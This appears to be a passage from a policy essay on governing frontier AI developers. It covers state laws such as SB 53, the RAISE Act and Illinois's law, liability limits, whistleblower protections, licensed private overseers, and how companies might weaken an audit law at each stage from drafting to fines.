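After the veto of SB 1047, California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier AI laws. If a bill has an independent 30 percent chance of passing in each of three states, the chance that at least one state passes it is 66 percent (1 − 0.7³). If the law covers every model sold in that state, most developers will have to comply.

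Outcomes in different states are not really independent, since the same companies lobby in every state and governors watch one another. New York's governor, for example, had the RAISE Act brought closer to California's law. Companies can also try to get Congress to override all the state laws at once, although a federal law with floor preemption would leave stricter state laws in force.

This design suits audits and disclosure better than a halt on training. A state can bar a company from selling an unaudited model to its residents, but it can't easily stop the company from training that model in another state. A halt would need a national government, and probably several.

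### Courts and whistleblowers

Liability depends less on a regulator, because an injured person can go to court even if officials would rather do nothing, and companies can't lobby a jury. But lawsuits can be slow. The tobacco companies' 1998 settlement came more than 40 years after smokers began to sue.

Liability is also a limited deterrent to catastrophes because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but its owners' expected loss is at most $2 billion, so they have too little reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance could close some of the gap if insurers were willing to offer it.

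Companies can also ask lawmakers to limit lawsuits, as Philip Morris did while supporting tobacco regulation.

Courts, auditors and regulators all need someone to tell them what happened inside a company. Illinois requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting process, with monthly updates for employees who file reports and quarterly summaries for directors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. In California, covered employees who suffer retaliation can sue and recover their legal fees. A company could limit leaks by telling fewer people about a risky project, or by giving the work to contractors, whom California lawmakers removed from SB 53's protections.

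### Private overseers with a government licence

Ball thinks a single government regulator would be too slow for AI. He proposes that governments license several private bodies to oversee AI companies, which would volunteer for oversight in return for some legal protection. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, so governments could see which methods worked. The bodies could also pass safety information between AI companies that might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

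This design addresses the shortage of expertise in government, but it recreates the incentive that led to failure in Gujarat. If developers choose their overseer, a body with a reputation for leniency will attract more of them. Something similar may have happened with credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

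Ball anticipates a race to the bottom among the private bodies and includes safeguards against it, including government oversight. But companies could lobby the government to tolerate a lenient body. Wei and colleagues also warn that auditors and developers meet at the same events and may come to share assumptions.

Part of Ball's idea has already reached California in SB 813, under which the state designates private organisations to assess AI. The bill's source was Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). A government could make such a system harder to capture by randomly assigning each developer to a licensed body. This would remove most of the competition that Ball wants, but the bodies could still develop different methods and governments could compare the results.

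### Following one audit law from draft to fine

Suppose a state legislator proposes that no developer may release a frontier model until an independent auditor has found its safeguards adequate and a state agency has approved the release. Companies could try to weaken the law at each stage.

| Stage | What a company could ask for | What would make this harder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting | A definition that leaves out its next model | Government engineers and public-interest groups at the first meetings |
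| Votes and signature | Audits after release instead of before | Similar bills in other states |
| Audit standards | Tests that its models already pass | Government staff who can design tests |
| Choice of auditor | The right to pick and pay one | Random assignment and a central fund |
| The audit | Less access and more redaction | Repeat tests and protected whistleblowers |
| Release decision | Automatic approval if the agency is late | No release without written approval |
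| Penalty | A low maximum fine | Fines that grow with revenue |

One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought the time before a proposal exists may matter most, because it determines what the draft looks like. If the first draft requires audits only after release, anyone who wants them before release will have to win a vote to change it.

The audit standards would probably attract less attention than the vote but could matter as much. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Financial auditors have had such standards for decades, but there is much less agreement on how to audit a frontier model. Companies will have a large part in writing the standards because they know the models best. If the standards are late, companies can ask to postpone the audits, as they did with the EU's high-risk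 rules.

Officials might also never see what the auditor found. Illinois developers have to publish only a "high-level summary", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, and the law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted report, according to DLA Piper (2026). The agency in this example would need that right to judge whether a release was safe.

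Once a model is ready, the company has the most to lose from delay and can tell the governor exactly what a refusal would cost. A deadline for the agency's decision could help either side, depending on what happens if the agency misses it. If the model is then approved automatically, companies benefit from an understaffed agency. If the company must still wait for a written answer, it has a reason to support a larger agency budget, though it may also press the agency to approve models quickly.

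Whether the company has to wait depends on the penalty. A model that brings in $10 billion a year earns about $27 million a day. A maximum fine of $1 million per violation, as in SB 53, would equal less than an hour of that revenue. Even the FRONTIER Act's penalty for breaking an emergency order, $10 million a day, would be less than the model earned. The law would need much larger fines or a court order to stop the release.

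### How much distance should officials keep?

The further officials stay from companies, the less they know about the systems they regulate. A regulator that never spoke to developers might require a test that no longer measured anything useful. Stricter limits require more of this knowledge. An official who knows little about AI can check whether a company has published a safety plan, but not whether a model is safe enough to release.

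In Finland and Ireland, tobacco companies can comment on proposed rules, but officials do not negotiate with them afterwards, according to *Who calls the shots in tobacco control policy?*. A few of the study's interviewees said the industry sometimes made useful suggestions for putting rules into practice. An AI regulator could likewise accept technical claims only in writing and publish them so that others could challenge them. The regulator's own engineers could check the parts that had to stay secret.

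Evaluators need more than written comments to judge a model before its release. Those who work inside a company, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to allow, can learn far more, but they may grow close to the people they are checking. A government could move them to a different developer every two years to reduce that risk. If evaluators needed six months to learn each new company's systems, they would spend a quarter of their time doing so.
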